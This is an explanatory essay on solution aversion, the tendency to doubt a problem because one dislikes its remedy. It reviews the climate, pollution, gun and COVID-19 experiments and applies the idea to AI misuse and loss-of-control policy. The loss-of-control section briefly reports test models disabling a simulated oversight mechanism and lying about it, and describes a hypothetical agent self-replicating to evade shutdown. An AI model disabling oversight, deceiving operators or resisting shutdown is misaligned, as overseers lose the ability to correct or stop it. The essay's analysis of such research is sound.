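# Solution aversion and resistance to AI risks whose remedies threaten industry

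## What solution aversion means, and two kinds of AI risk

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt that a problem is real or serious because one dislikes the remedy. Someone who hates the idea of a carbon tax, for example, may become less convinced that the planet is warming. Campbell and Kay, then at Duke University's business school, named the tendency in *Solution Aversion* (2014) and tested the idea on climate change, air pollution and crime. Solution attraction is the reverse, in which people rate a problem as more serious because they like the remedy. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) uses both terms.

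The idea bears on AI policy because the remedies people propose for AI risks differ greatly in how much they would restrict developers. Some would have a developer block one kind of request, while others would slow the whole industry. If disliking a remedy makes people less likely to believe in the problem, then a warning that ends in a call to slow down will lose support whether or not it is true. AI politics since 2023 can look like an example of this, but it is harder to say whether it is one without separating some judgements that people tend to conflate.

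### Three judgements about a danger

Anyone deciding what to do about a danger has to judge whether the problem exists, how serious it is, and whether a given remedy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. These judgments are easy to confuse in conversation, where "I don't buy it" can be a reply to any of them.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a harm worth 1,000 units of any currency. The expected harm (chance times size) is 20, and a remedy that halves the chance removes 10 of that. If the remedy costs 3, it is worth buying, with a net gain of 7. If it costs 30, it is not, because it brings a net loss of 20. The chance of harm without the remedy is 2% in both cases, because a remedy's cost is not evidence of how likely the harm is. Campbell makes the same point in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*: logically, a proposed remedy should not influence belief in the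 problem, but in the experiments it did.

Solution aversion occurs when hearing about a costly remedy lowers someone's estimate of the risk itself. In this example, a listener hears about the remedy that costs 30 and lowers their estimate of the chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%. That remedy was already not worth its cost, so the lower estimate doesn't change the decision about it. But at 0.5%, the remedy that costs 3 appears to save only 2.5, so the listener wrongly rejects it too. The same happens if the chance stays at 2% but the listener's estimate of the harm falls from 1,000 units to 250. In both cases the listener counts their dislike of the remedy twice, once as a cost, which is appropriate, and again as a reason to think the risk is smaller.

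A person facing the remedy at 30 does not need to deny the danger. They can consistently say, "The danger is real and I would rather live with it." But that is awkward to say in public, which may be part of why people drift towards saying there is no danger.

A remedy's cost can also properly affect how much evidence a person wants before acting. The remedy that costs 30 is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is above 6%, while for the one that costs 3 the threshold is 0.6%. So a legislator who says "I would need far stronger evidence before I voted for that" may be reasoning correctly. This makes solution aversion harder to detect outside experiments, because "The evidence isn't good enough" can mean either that the person requires more evidence for a costly remedy or that their dislike of the remedy has lowered their estimate of the risk.

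Disliking a remedy can also distort people's judgment of how well it works. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, asked people in the United Kingdom about stricter rules on CO2 emissions and had them evaluate two invented studies, one in which the rules cut emissions and one in which they raised them. Across two samples, of 556 and 1,198 people, participants' earlier attitude to the rules predicted how they read the data. This bias affects judgments about whether the remedy works, while solution aversion affects judgments about the problem itself, and one person can presumably have both.

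### Motivated reasoning

Solution aversion is a special case of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a conclusion affects how a person judges the evidence. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of a large and contested experimental literature, gives the classic account. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with an accuracy goal, such as those who expect to justify their judgement to others, usually take more care and show fewer of the familiar biases, provided that they know a better way to reason. A directional goal changes which memories, beliefs and rules of inference come to mind, so people find support for the answer they want without noticing that their search was one-sided. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from earlier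 researchers.

Kunda argues that this bias is limited because people need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. When they cannot construct one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. If that is right, dislike of a remedy should affect belief in the risk most when the evidence is thin or contested, and very little when it is clear.

One of Kunda's own experiments, from 1987, illustrates this. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, and it made a difference among women only when the article described the health risks as serious. The comparison with men serves to rule out the possibility that heavy coffee drinkers doubted the article because they already believed coffee was harmless, not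 because they wanted it to be. If prior belief were the reason, men who drank a lot of coffee should have doubted the article too.

The same alternative explanation, that people are relying on prior beliefs and not on wishes, is a problem throughout the field. Kunda also cites a 1965 study in which smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than nonsmokers did. The difference may reflect motivated reasoning, or it may only show that people who already thought cigarettes were fairly safe were more likely to smoke.

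Motivated reasoning seems to feel like ordinary criticism to the person doing it. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies on deterrence with opposite results. People on each side criticized the methods of the study that contradicted their view, saying that the sample was too small or that the researchers had not controlled for something important. These are reasonable objections, but the participants applied them unevenly.

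The caffeine experiment comes close to showing solution aversion but does not isolate it. A woman who drinks six cups of coffee a day has two reasons to dislike the article: she may fall ill, and she may have to give up coffee. Only the second is solution aversion, and the experiment cannot separate it from the first. As Campbell told Duke Today, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." To isolate that effect, a researcher has to keep the danger fixed and vary the cure.

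An earlier finding on the environment leaves the same ambiguity. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic*, Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith found in 2010 that people who defend the existing order are more likely to deny environmental problems. The researchers measured this defensiveness, which psychologists call system justification, by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "Most policies serve the greater good". It statistically accounted for part of the gap in support for the environment between conservatives and liberals, and between men and women. But the correlation cannot show whether these people object to the remedy, which would change a system they like, or to the accusation that the system did something wrong.

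### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts guided, lists deepfakes, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical risks as examples, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A person with no laboratory training might, for instance, get a chatbot to explain, step by step, how to produce a dangerous virus. Several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models could help novices in this way.

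Those safeguards resemble what a targeted control would require. A targeted control is a rule aimed at a particular dangerous use, user or capability, which lets development as a whole continue. For example, a law could require developers to make a model refuse questions about growing the virus. The developer would have to build a filter, which might annoy some biologists, but could keep selling the model.

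Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of their developers and operators and that nobody can reliably correct or stop. A clear example would be an AI agent that copied itself to servers its operator couldn't reach and kept damaging other people's computers after the operator tried to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar definition and explicitly includes a slower loss of control, in which people passively hand it over without any system trying to take it.

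Two people arguing about loss of control may therefore mean very different things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale by Stix and colleagues that classifies events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" is minor and easy to stop. "Bounded" loss of control is severe but people can still end it, while "strict" loss of control is severe and they cannot. In some laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Nobody was harmed, so this is at most a deviation. The experts who think human extinction is possible are talking about strict loss of control. A politician who dismisses "loss of control" could be dismissing the laboratory behavior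 or the strict kind.

Misuse and loss of control also overlap somewhat. A person might deliberately set an AI system loose, which would be both. Uuk and colleagues note that an ability such as autonomous replication matters for both threats. Still, the two can usually be told apart by whether a human intends the harm, as in misuse, or the system does something its makers and operators did not intend, as in loss of control.

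Frontier development is the training and release of the most capable AI models. Some remedies apply to all of this work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 by slowing the research that leads to it. Adding a filter to a model would not satisfy that proposal, which would delay the product of any company whose business is building the next model.

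### The hypothesis about AI

Together, these concepts suggest the hypothesis that warnings about loss of control lose support because they imply slowing frontier development, while warnings about misuse imply only targeted controls that leave the industry intact. The hypothesis contains three claims.

- The two risks imply remedies of different cost to the industry.
- Officials give loss of control less weight than misuse.
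- The difference in cost causes the difference in weight.

One can grant the difference in cost and the difference in weight and still doubt that either has anything to do with the other.

The difference in cost depends on the remedies that advocates actually attach to each risk and that officials have in mind when they hear about it. Some remedies for loss of control are fairly cheap, such as limiting an AI agent's permissions or testing it under more realistic conditions. And a government frightened enough about biological weapons could choose a costly remedy, such as holding back powerful models altogether.

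The evidence is mixed on how much weight policymakers give to risks such as loss of control of AI. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that need assessment, which suggests it is not being neglected. But *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes policymakers as inclined to dismiss risks to humanity's survival as overblown and speculative, and as having moved away from them at the Paris AI summit of 2025. Brookings approves of this for now, arguing that resources are short and other AI risks are more urgent. An official could accept this argument about priorities without lowering their estimate of the danger, which would not be solution aversion.

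The causal claim is hard to establish, because officials might rate loss of control lower simply on the evidence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and concluded that the studies make it "weakly plausible". They say this describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. No study did well on external validity, meaning whether its results would carry over from an artificial test to real use. For the most dangerous properties this may never improve much, since a sufficiently realistic test would be irresponsible to run. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so hostility is unlikely to explain the lukewarm verdict. The systems they assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier, and an official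 deciding in late 2026 has newer evidence. But as they point out, a risk with a complicated causal story can still look less well evidenced than a simple one even when the danger is comparable. An official who never considered the industry's interests might therefore still worry more about misuse.

Thin evidence is also consistent with solution aversion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control unusually ambiguous, and on Kunda's account ambiguity is what allows a directional goal to influence judgment. Officials' doubts about the risk can't show whether the cause is thin evidence or solution aversion, since both predict doubt. One could distinguish the two by keeping the danger and the evidence the same, changing only the remedy, and checking whether estimates of the risk change. Such a comparison is rarely possible in politics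 but can be made in a laboratory. In Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, everyone read the same forecast of warming, and only the policy that followed it differed.

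## The 2014 experiments on climate, air pollution and crime

Campbell and Kay ran four studies, three on the environment and one on crime. They wanted to explain why Republicans in the United States doubt climate science so much more than Democrats do. They suggested that some Republicans doubt it because the remedies people usually hear about, such as limits on emissions, conflict with Republican beliefs about government and markets. Two other popular explanations are that doubters lack information and that global warming is so frightening that people prefer not to believe in it. Neither explains the party gap very well, because Republicans and Democrats can read the same reports and have about the same reason to be afraid.

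If Campbell and Kay are right, Republicans should be less doubtful of a warming forecast when it comes with a remedy they like. The remedy should make no difference if their doubts come from missing information or from fear of warming.

### Party and expected harm to the economy

Before testing that prediction, Campbell and Kay surveyed 189 people to see whether those with a low opinion of the remedies also tended to doubt climate change. They asked whether people agreed with a scientific estimate of climate change, and 60% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats did. They also asked how likely it was that humans were causing climate change, how the remedies would affect the economy, and how strongly people believed in free markets.

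The blog post *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014) quotes average scores on human causation of 4.83 for Republicans and 6.49 for Democrats. On the remedies' economic effect, Republicans averaged −0.42 and Democrats 0.55, so Republicans expected slight harm and Democrats a slight benefit. Republicans also scored much higher on free-market belief, averaging 82 to Democrats' 59.

Campbell and Kay found that expected economic harm mediated the party gap, meaning that people's expectations about the economy statistically accounted for part of the gap in belief. The parties differed by 0.97 points in their economic expectations. Suppose that, among members of the same party, each extra point of optimism about the economy goes with 0.3 points more belief in human causation. Economic expectations would then account for 0.97 × 0.3, or about 0.29 points, of the 1.66-point party gap in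 belief, or 18%.

The 0.3 is only an illustration. Given how widely the answers varied, the true figure could be at most about 0.76, and only if people's answers to the two questions were perfectly correlated. Even then, economic worries would account for about 0.74 of the 1.66 points, or 44%. So unless the survey measured those worries badly, most of the party gap on human causation came from something else. This is consistent with Campbell and Kay, who claim only that a conflict with the remedies may partly explain Republican skepticism.

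A survey like this also can't show which belief came first. Someone who thinks the warming is natural will see only costs in an emission limit, and so will expect it to hurt the economy. Doubt about the problem would then cause the dislike of the remedy, which is the reverse of solution aversion but would produce the same correlation.

### The same forecast with two remedies

In the second study, Campbell and Kay dealt with this by choosing which remedy each person read about. They recruited 81 Democrats and 40 Republicans. Everyone read that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, forecast a 3.2-degree rise in global temperatures this century. Some participants then read that the United States could help by enforcing limits on emissions. The others read that it could help, and make a profit, by leading the world in green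 technology. Participants then gave their own estimates of the rise, and Campbell and Kay counted an answer of 3.0 degrees or more as accepting the forecast.

Among Republicans, 22% of those who had read about emission limits accepted the forecast, compared with 55% of those who had read about green technology. Democrats were about equally likely to accept it whichever remedy they had read about.

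Campbell and Kay also measured whether people believed that climate change is real, human-caused and fixable. The difference on this broader measure was larger:

| | Emission limits | Profitable green technology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 17% | 64% | +47 points |
| Democrats | 84% | 80% | −4 points |

These two sets of figures are easy to mix up. For example, the Bangor Daily News article *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reported that 17% and 64% of Republicans agreed with the IPCC's estimate, but the shares for that question were 22% and 55%.

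The Republicans' 47 points may not all come from the clash between emission limits and their politics. Perhaps the passage about green technology was simply better written, and would make anyone take climate change more seriously. The Democrats provide a check on this, because they read the same two passages. Subtracting their change from the Republicans' change gives a difference of differences:

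(64 − 17) − (80 − 84) = 47 − (−4) = 51 points

The switch from regulation to technology raised belief by about 51 points more among Republicans than among Democrats. If the passage had persuaded both groups equally, the difference would have been near zero.

Democrats' high starting level of belief does not explain why they failed to respond. Among those who read about emission limits, 84% believed, so a more persuasive passage could have raised that share by at most 16 points. Odds, the ratio of believers to nonbelievers, take account of this limit. The Republican odds rose from about 0.2 to about 1.75, nearly a ninefold increase. The same increase in odds would have moved Democrats from 84% to about 98%, but only 80% of those who read about technology believed.

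The experiment does not show that Democrats are immune to solution aversion, because both remedies were acceptable to them, whereas Republicans liked one and disliked the other. Campbell told VICE News that the technology policy was "not an intensive free market solution that Democrats would normally be against." It also addressed a problem Democrats cared about, and most of them accept some role for markets.

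### How much 40 Republicans can show

The climate experiment attracted most of the attention. According to Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014), a New York Magazine headline said that solution aversion "can help explain why some people don't believe in climate change." The experiment's evidence for this claim comes from the answers of 40 Republicans.

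The percentages reveal how many of them read each passage. Only one way of dividing 40 people produces 22% and 17% in one group and 55% and 64% in the other, which is 18 people and 22 people. So 4 of the 18 Republicans who read about emission limits accepted the forecast, and 12 of the 22 who read about green technology did. The standard formula for the uncertainty in a difference between two proportions is

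difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With these numbers it gives 32 points plus or minus 28, or a 95% interval from about 4 to 61 points. (The difference is 33 points if one subtracts the rounded percentages.) An effect of 4 points would hardly matter in politics, and one of 61 would mean that the remedy decides what most Republicans believe. The experiment is compatible with both.

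The gap is also only just distinguishable from no effect. If one more Republican had accepted the forecast after reading about emission limits, or one fewer after reading about technology, the interval would have included zero. If the remedy made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time according to the chi-squared test and slightly over 5% according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 5%, so whether this result counts as significant depends on the test.

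Small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With groups of 18 and 22 people, a difference has to reach about 30 points to count as significant. Suppose the true difference is 20 points, with 30% of Republicans accepting the forecast after reading about regulation and 50% after reading about technology. An experiment of this size would give a significant result only about one time in four, and the difference it reported would then be 30 points or more. The effect could therefore be real but much smaller than 33 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, researchers would need about 90 Republicans in each group. Campbell and Kay acknowledged when the paper came out that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

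The result on the broader measure is statistically stronger. If the Democrats were split about evenly between the two passages, the interval around the 51-point figure runs from roughly 20 to 82 points, well away from zero. But this measure is a worse test of solution aversion than the narrower one, because it includes whether climate change is fixable. A Republican who accepts that humans are warming the planet but thinks that emission limits achieve nothing might well say that the problem can't be fixed after reading about emission limits, and that it can after reading about green technology. Their answers would differ only because they think one remedy works and the other doesn't. Some of the 51 points may come from people like this.

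The cut-off at 3.0 degrees also makes the cleaner measure harder to interpret. It is sensible because it allows for people who round 3.2 down to 3, but it treats 2.9 degrees as a rejection of the forecast. Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) described people who dislike the policy implications of a finding as inclined to "deny the problem even exists." A participant who expected 2.5 degrees of warming disagreed only about the size of the problem.

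The percentages also don't show how far opinions moved. If the Republicans' estimates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of 1 degree, a rise from 22% to 55% would mean that the average estimate was about 0.9 degrees higher in the technology group. But if the estimates were bunched around 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same percentages would mean that the average was only about a quarter of a degree higher, which would be a trivial change of opinion about the climate.

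### What the comparison leaves open

Campbell and Kay did not include a group that read the forecast without a remedy, so the 33-point difference could have arisen because emission limits lowered belief (solution aversion), because green technology raised it (solution attraction), or both. Kafka and colleagues found evidence of both effects in later experiments.

The survey of 189 people is a rough substitute for the missing control group. In it, 60% of Republicans accepted the scientific estimate, close to the 55% who did so after reading about green technology and far above the 22% who did so after reading about emission limits. This looks like solution aversion, since reading about emission limits seems to have lowered acceptance while reading about green technology had little effect.

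But the comparison is a problem for the larger argument. Campbell and Kay argue that Republicans are skeptical partly because they dislike the remedies people usually discuss. If so, Republicans in an ordinary survey should already have regulation in mind when they answer, and their acceptance should be closer to 22% than to 60%. The two samples contained different people and the questions may not have matched exactly, so this is far from a refutation. Still, it suggests that explicitly mentioning emission limits may affect Republicans' answers in a way that the everyday association of those limits with climate change does not. An experiment with a no-remedy group could have tested this directly.

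The passages also differed in both government coercion and cost to companies. Emission limits involve both, while green technology, as participants read about it, involved neither and promised a profit. A Republican might object to the coercion or to the cost, and the experiment didn't test the two separately. This gap is important for AI policy because the hypothesis there concerns remedies that are costly to an industry. If government interference itself put the Republicans off, even a cheap rule for AI companies could provoke the same reaction, while an expensive slowdown that the companies agreed among themselves might not. The technology passage may also have sounded more like something a Republican politician would say, which would make it a party cue, meaning information about which side backs a position.

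Finally, the 81 Democrats and 40 Republicans all took part online and were not a cross-section of the country. Republicans who sign up for online studies may be more open to changing their minds than those who don't. The two groups of Republicans can still be compared, since both came from the same pool, but it is unsafe to treat 22% and 55% as estimates for Republicans in general.

### Air pollution and belief in free markets

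Republicans and Democrats differ in more than their views on markets, so comparing the parties can't isolate the effect of those views. For their third study, Campbell and Kay recruited 120 Republicans and measured how strongly each believed in free markets. They also changed the topic to air pollution. Participants judged how likely pollution was to cause health problems, with either government regulation or a market-friendly policy as the remedy.

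If an objection to regulation makes people doubt the danger, the remedy should matter most to the Republicans who believe most strongly in free markets. A simple equation expresses this:

belief = a + b × remedy + c × ideology + d × (remedy × ideology)

Here "remedy" is 0 for regulation and 1 for the market-friendly policy, and "ideology" is a person's score for free-market belief. Switching from regulation to the market-friendly policy changes a person's belief by b + d × ideology. If d is zero, the switch affects all Republicans equally. Campbell and Kay predicted and found a positive d, meaning that the switch raised belief more among those with higher scores.

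This reasoning is the same as in the climate experiment's difference of differences, but it compares degrees of free-market belief instead of the two parties. The air pollution experiment answers some of the objections to the climate experiment. About 60 Republicans considered each remedy, instead of around 20. If the market-friendly text had just been more convincing, it should also have raised belief among Republicans with low free-market scores. Air pollution is also less partisan than climate change, and fewer people have a settled position on it to defend.

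Campbell and Kay controlled which remedy each participant read about, but not how strongly that person believed in free markets. The Republicans with the strongest free-market beliefs may also have been the most loyal to their party, or have followed different news. Any of these traits could explain why they responded more strongly to the remedy. If the result is sound, the study does establish that the response varied among Republicans, so party membership alone can't account for it.

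A sample of 120 people is still small for this kind of test. The result would count as significant only if the effect of the remedy grew by more than a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of free-market belief. As in the climate experiment, a real but modest effect would often go undetected, and the estimate of one that reached significance would probably be too large.

### Break-ins and gun laws

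Until then, Campbell and Kay had looked for solution aversion only among Republicans. That left open the possibility that conservatives are unusually prone to denying inconvenient facts. Campbell rejected this view, arguing that people anywhere on the political spectrum deny facts that threaten their ideology. To test his claim in the fourth study, they needed a problem whose remedy would offend people with more liberal views.

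Campbell and Kay recruited 198 people, some who supported gun control and some who supported gun rights, for an experiment on violence by home intruders. One version of the material presented stricter gun laws as the remedy, and the other presented looser ones. Participants then rated how serious the problem was.

Supporters of gun control rated the violence as less serious when the remedy was looser gun laws. This reverses the political pattern of the climate result and is the paper's only direct evidence of solution aversion on the liberal side. Supporters of gun rights rated the violence as slightly less serious when the remedy was gun control, as the theory predicts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

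The size of the effect among gun-control supporters is harder to determine from secondary accounts. *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* prints their average ratings as 0.21 with the stricter laws and 0.55 with the looser ones, the reverse of what the accompanying sentence describes. The post is missing minus signs, including the one in the Republicans' −0.42 on the economy. For the sentence to be right, the second average must be −0.55, but the first could be 0.21 or −0.21, so the difference is either 0.76 or 0.34 points. With a standard deviation of about 0.8, the smaller difference would be a moderate effect and the larger a strong one.

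Gun-rights supporters may still have the bias despite the weak result. If the 198 participants had been split evenly, each of the four groups would have had about 50 people, and a difference below roughly 0.3 points would not have been significant. The subject may also have weakened the effect. Fear of an armed intruder is a common argument for owning a gun, so gun-rights supporters have reason to take break-ins seriously whatever remedy they have just read about. Republicans in the climate experiment had no comparable reason to believe in warming.

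A further problem is that the forecast and the remedy were more closely connected in this study than in the climate experiment, where a participant could accept either without the other. According to the Bangor Daily News, liberals were more concerned about intruder violence when told that gun control would reduce it than when told that gun control would increase it. Both are claims about what causes the violence as well as what to do about it. They may also bring different crimes to mind. An argument for stricter laws suggests an armed burglar, while an argument for looser laws suggests an unarmed homeowner, and readers could reasonably find the armed burglar more alarming.

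If the article about stricter laws had simply made the violence sound worse, however, gun-rights supporters should have rated it as more serious too. They leaned slightly the other way, which counts against that explanation. A subtler one remains possible. Someone who favors gun control probably thinks it doesn't increase violence, and so has some reason to distrust an article that claims it does, including what the article says about break-ins. That person would lower their rating because the source seemed unreliable, whether or not they disliked the remedy.

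## Later tests of the effect, 2015 to 2026

Nobody seems to have published a stand-alone direct replication of any of Campbell and Kay's four studies, meaning a repeat with the same materials and measures on a new sample. This is a serious gap, because the best-known result comes from 40 Republicans. Later researchers have mostly tested the idea with a different topic, remedy or measure. Such experiments can make solution aversion more believable if they succeed, but a failure is weak evidence against it because the changes might explain the result.

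Some research cited alongside the 2014 paper also measures something other than solution aversion. Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, discuss Campbell and Kay's result together with studies of how to word climate policies. In one of these, Hardisty and colleagues found that calling a charge a "carbon offset" instead of a "carbon tax" removed the political divide in support for regulation. This shows that people prefer a policy whose name suits them. To test for solution aversion, the researchers would have had to measure whether the name changed what people thought about global warming.

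The doctoral dissertation *A New Journalism for a New Climate* reports an experiment in which 368 people read about climate remedies from either government or business. Their support for climate policy varied with ideology in a way that fits solution aversion, but support for a remedy doesn't show whether they doubted the problem itself.

### The climate design applied to COVID-19

The closest thing to an independent replication is a study about the pandemic. In September 2020, researchers outside Campbell and Kay's group recruited 611 Americans online, about half Republicans and half Democrats, and kept the 438 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Each participant watched one of two one-minute videos about dealing with COVID-19, one emphasizing strict government policies and the other market competition.

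Both videos ended with the same expert projections, that 280,000 Americans would have died by the end of 2020 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimate for each scenario on a slider from 200,000 to 600,000.

As the theory predicts, conservatives and strong believers in free markets gave higher estimates after the market video than after the government one, while the estimates of liberals and of people with weaker free-market beliefs did not differ significantly. But the effect appeared in only half of the places where it should have:

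| Did the effect of the video depend on... | Deaths if people follow the guidelines | Deaths if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| political ideology? | Yes | No clear sign |
| belief in free markets? | No clear sign | Yes |

Some of these results could be due to chance. If the videos had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one test would be significant about 19% of the time, and two or more between 1% and 2% of the time. But the same 438 people supplied all the answers, so the tests were not independent and the chance of two false positives was higher. The researchers described their hypotheses as partially supported.

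The estimate for the scenario without guidelines is the better measure of the problem, because it concerns how many people the virus would kill if nobody did much about it. Free-market belief mattered for this estimate, as it did in the 2014 air pollution study, but political ideology did not.

The other estimate has its own advantage over the broader measure in the climate experiment, on which a Republican who merely thought emission limits useless could look like a climate skeptic. In the COVID-19 experiment, a conservative who thinks government rules are useless should expect more deaths when people follow them, yet conservatives gave lower estimates after the government video. Doubts about whether the remedy works therefore can't easily explain the result.

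Liberals were less willing to support emergency authorization of COVID-19 vaccines after watching the market video, but their estimates of the danger barely changed. The authorization question was again about a remedy, so the experiment adds no evidence of solution aversion among liberals. Until 2025, the only such evidence came from one study of break-ins and gun laws.

As in 2014, there was no group without a remedy, so the experiment can't separate solution aversion from solution attraction.

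### Geoengineering and trust in climate evidence

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues had already run a much larger experiment that did include a comparison group. In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), they surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Some participants read a news article in which scientists called for tighter limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Others read one in which scientists called for research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight back into space. The comparison group read about something unrelated. Everyone then read the same account of a climate study and judged how valid the study was.

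Kahan and colleagues classified people by cultural outlook rather than party. People who favor hierarchy and individual enterprise tend to trust climate research less than people who favor equality and collective responsibility. Among participants who had read about geoengineering, the two groups disagreed less about whether a climate study was valid.

However, the gap may have narrowed because the individualists trusted the study more once it no longer seemed to lead only to emission limits. Or the egalitarians may have trusted it less because they disliked the idea of tampering with the atmosphere. Solution aversion could explain either change, but only the first would help get the public to take climate change more seriously.

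Geoengineering is a useful remedy to study because, like a targeted control on AI, it would let the industry behind the problem continue. Kahan and colleagues presented it as an addition to emission limits, which individualists dislike. If their result is right, people may only need to hear that an unwelcome remedy isn't the only one before they will look at the evidence fairly, even if that remedy is still being considered.

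Kahan and colleagues tested whether hearing about a technical fix makes people less worried, and found that readers of the geoengineering article were slightly more concerned about climate change than the comparison group. Other experiments have had different results, including one by Hornsey, Fielding and colleagues, described by Rode and Ditto, in which an optimistic message gave people more hope but made them see less risk in climate change. This makes solution aversion hard to measure, because a remedy can lower someone's estimate of a risk by making the problem sound as if somebody is dealing with it, even if the person doesn't dislike the remedy.

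Kahan and colleagues also had a different explanation, that people respond to what a message seems to imply about their group and its values. Emission limits imply that industry has gone too far, whereas geoengineering implies that human ingenuity can solve the problem. Someone might react to that implication without weighing what either remedy would do. Their experiment can't separate this reaction from dislike of the remedy, because any article about emission limits could provoke both.

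### Issues on which liberals and conservatives agreed

People in the climate and COVID-19 experiments already held opinions that followed party lines. A Republican who had heard for twenty years that climate change was exaggerated may have been repeating an old argument when the experiment mentioned emission limits. Kafka and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with issues that concerned liberals and conservatives about equally. In four experiments, they paired such issues with remedies that suited one side or the other, and the two sides' levels of concern then diverged.

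Because the two groups start out equal, researchers can also tell solution aversion from solution attraction. Suppose, in an invented example, that liberals and conservatives both rated an issue at 5.0 on a seven-point scale. After reading about a remedy that liberals like, liberals rated the issue at 5.4 and conservatives at 4.5. Attraction among liberals accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.9-point gap, and aversion among conservatives accounts for the other 0.5. A researcher who saw only the second pair of ratings would know the size of the gap but not whose ratings had changed. Kafka and colleagues found both attraction and aversion.

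Solution aversion can lead people to deny a danger because they dislike what addressing it would require of them. If support for a remedy can also lead people to exaggerate a problem, an effect called solution attraction, then people who already want to rein in technology companies may be overestimating the risk of losing control of AI. A gap between their estimates and those of people who oppose such limits does not show which group is closer to the truth.

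Kafka and colleagues measured something slightly different from what Campbell and Kay measured in 2014. They measured issue salience, which they define as how important or concerning people find an issue and how much attention or priority it deserves. Priority can reasonably depend on the remedy. A town council facing two equally harmful problems should probably start with the one it knows how to fix. Likewise, a conservative who reads that the only remedy for a problem is a large government program may still think the problem is just as harmful but give it lower priority.

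Ratings of how serious an issue is can't be explained this way. Kafka and colleagues describe solution aversion as denying a problem's severity, so they evidently think that more than priorities changed. Still, the experiments are stronger evidence that remedies affect what people want to talk about than whether they believe in a danger. The effect on what people talk about may matter just as much in politics, since governments don't make policy on a risk that nobody puts on the agenda.

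In the third experiment, Kafka and colleagues also found evidence that zero-sum beliefs play a role. People with these beliefs think one party can gain only if the other loses. If the other side is proposing the remedy, admitting that the problem is serious helps that side, so they see it as a loss even if the remedy itself would do them no harm.

If zero-sum beliefs account for most of the effect, the hypothesis about AI needs some revision, because people could be averse to a cheap remedy from the opposing party but might not be averse to an expensive one from their own. Whether concern about loss of control loses support would then depend on who was calling for a slowdown and who would claim the credit.

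The examples that Kafka and Campbell use to explain their work have the same ambiguity. According to *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About*, a newsletter post about their appearance on the Outrage Overload podcast, one example is childhood obesity, an issue that was hard to object to until Michelle Obama championed changes to school lunches. Because the remedy arrived together with a prominent Democrat's support for it, it is unclear which put Republicans off. Another example is COVID-19, on which Americans broadly agreed at first and then split after mask mandates and shutdowns. But other events in those months, including a president playing down the disease, could also have contributed to the split.

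The post's practical advice includes offering several remedies, so that people who dislike one don't have to reject the whole issue. This fits what Kahan and colleagues found when they added geoengineering to emission limits. The post also recommends avoiding zero-sum framing, advice that follows from the third experiment.

Campbell and Kay wrote the original paper and, with a third author, the 2025 one. Researchers often extend their own work, but a second success from the same people is weaker evidence than one from a group with no stake in the theory. The independent test on COVID-19 was only a partial success.

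### When the remedy costs people their own money

In most of these experiments, participants who disliked the remedy did so on political grounds. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, looked at a more material motive in a broadly representative sample of 4,000 American adults. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had results and would publish the paper whatever they found.

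Stoetzer and Zimmermann let some participants either give $20 to organizations that fight climate change or keep it. Others could only decide which of the organizations should get the money. Keeping the $20 is easier to justify if humans aren't causing climate change, so the first group had a motive to deny human responsibility that the second group didn't. Motivated reasoning should therefore have made the first group more skeptical, but they found no evidence that it did.

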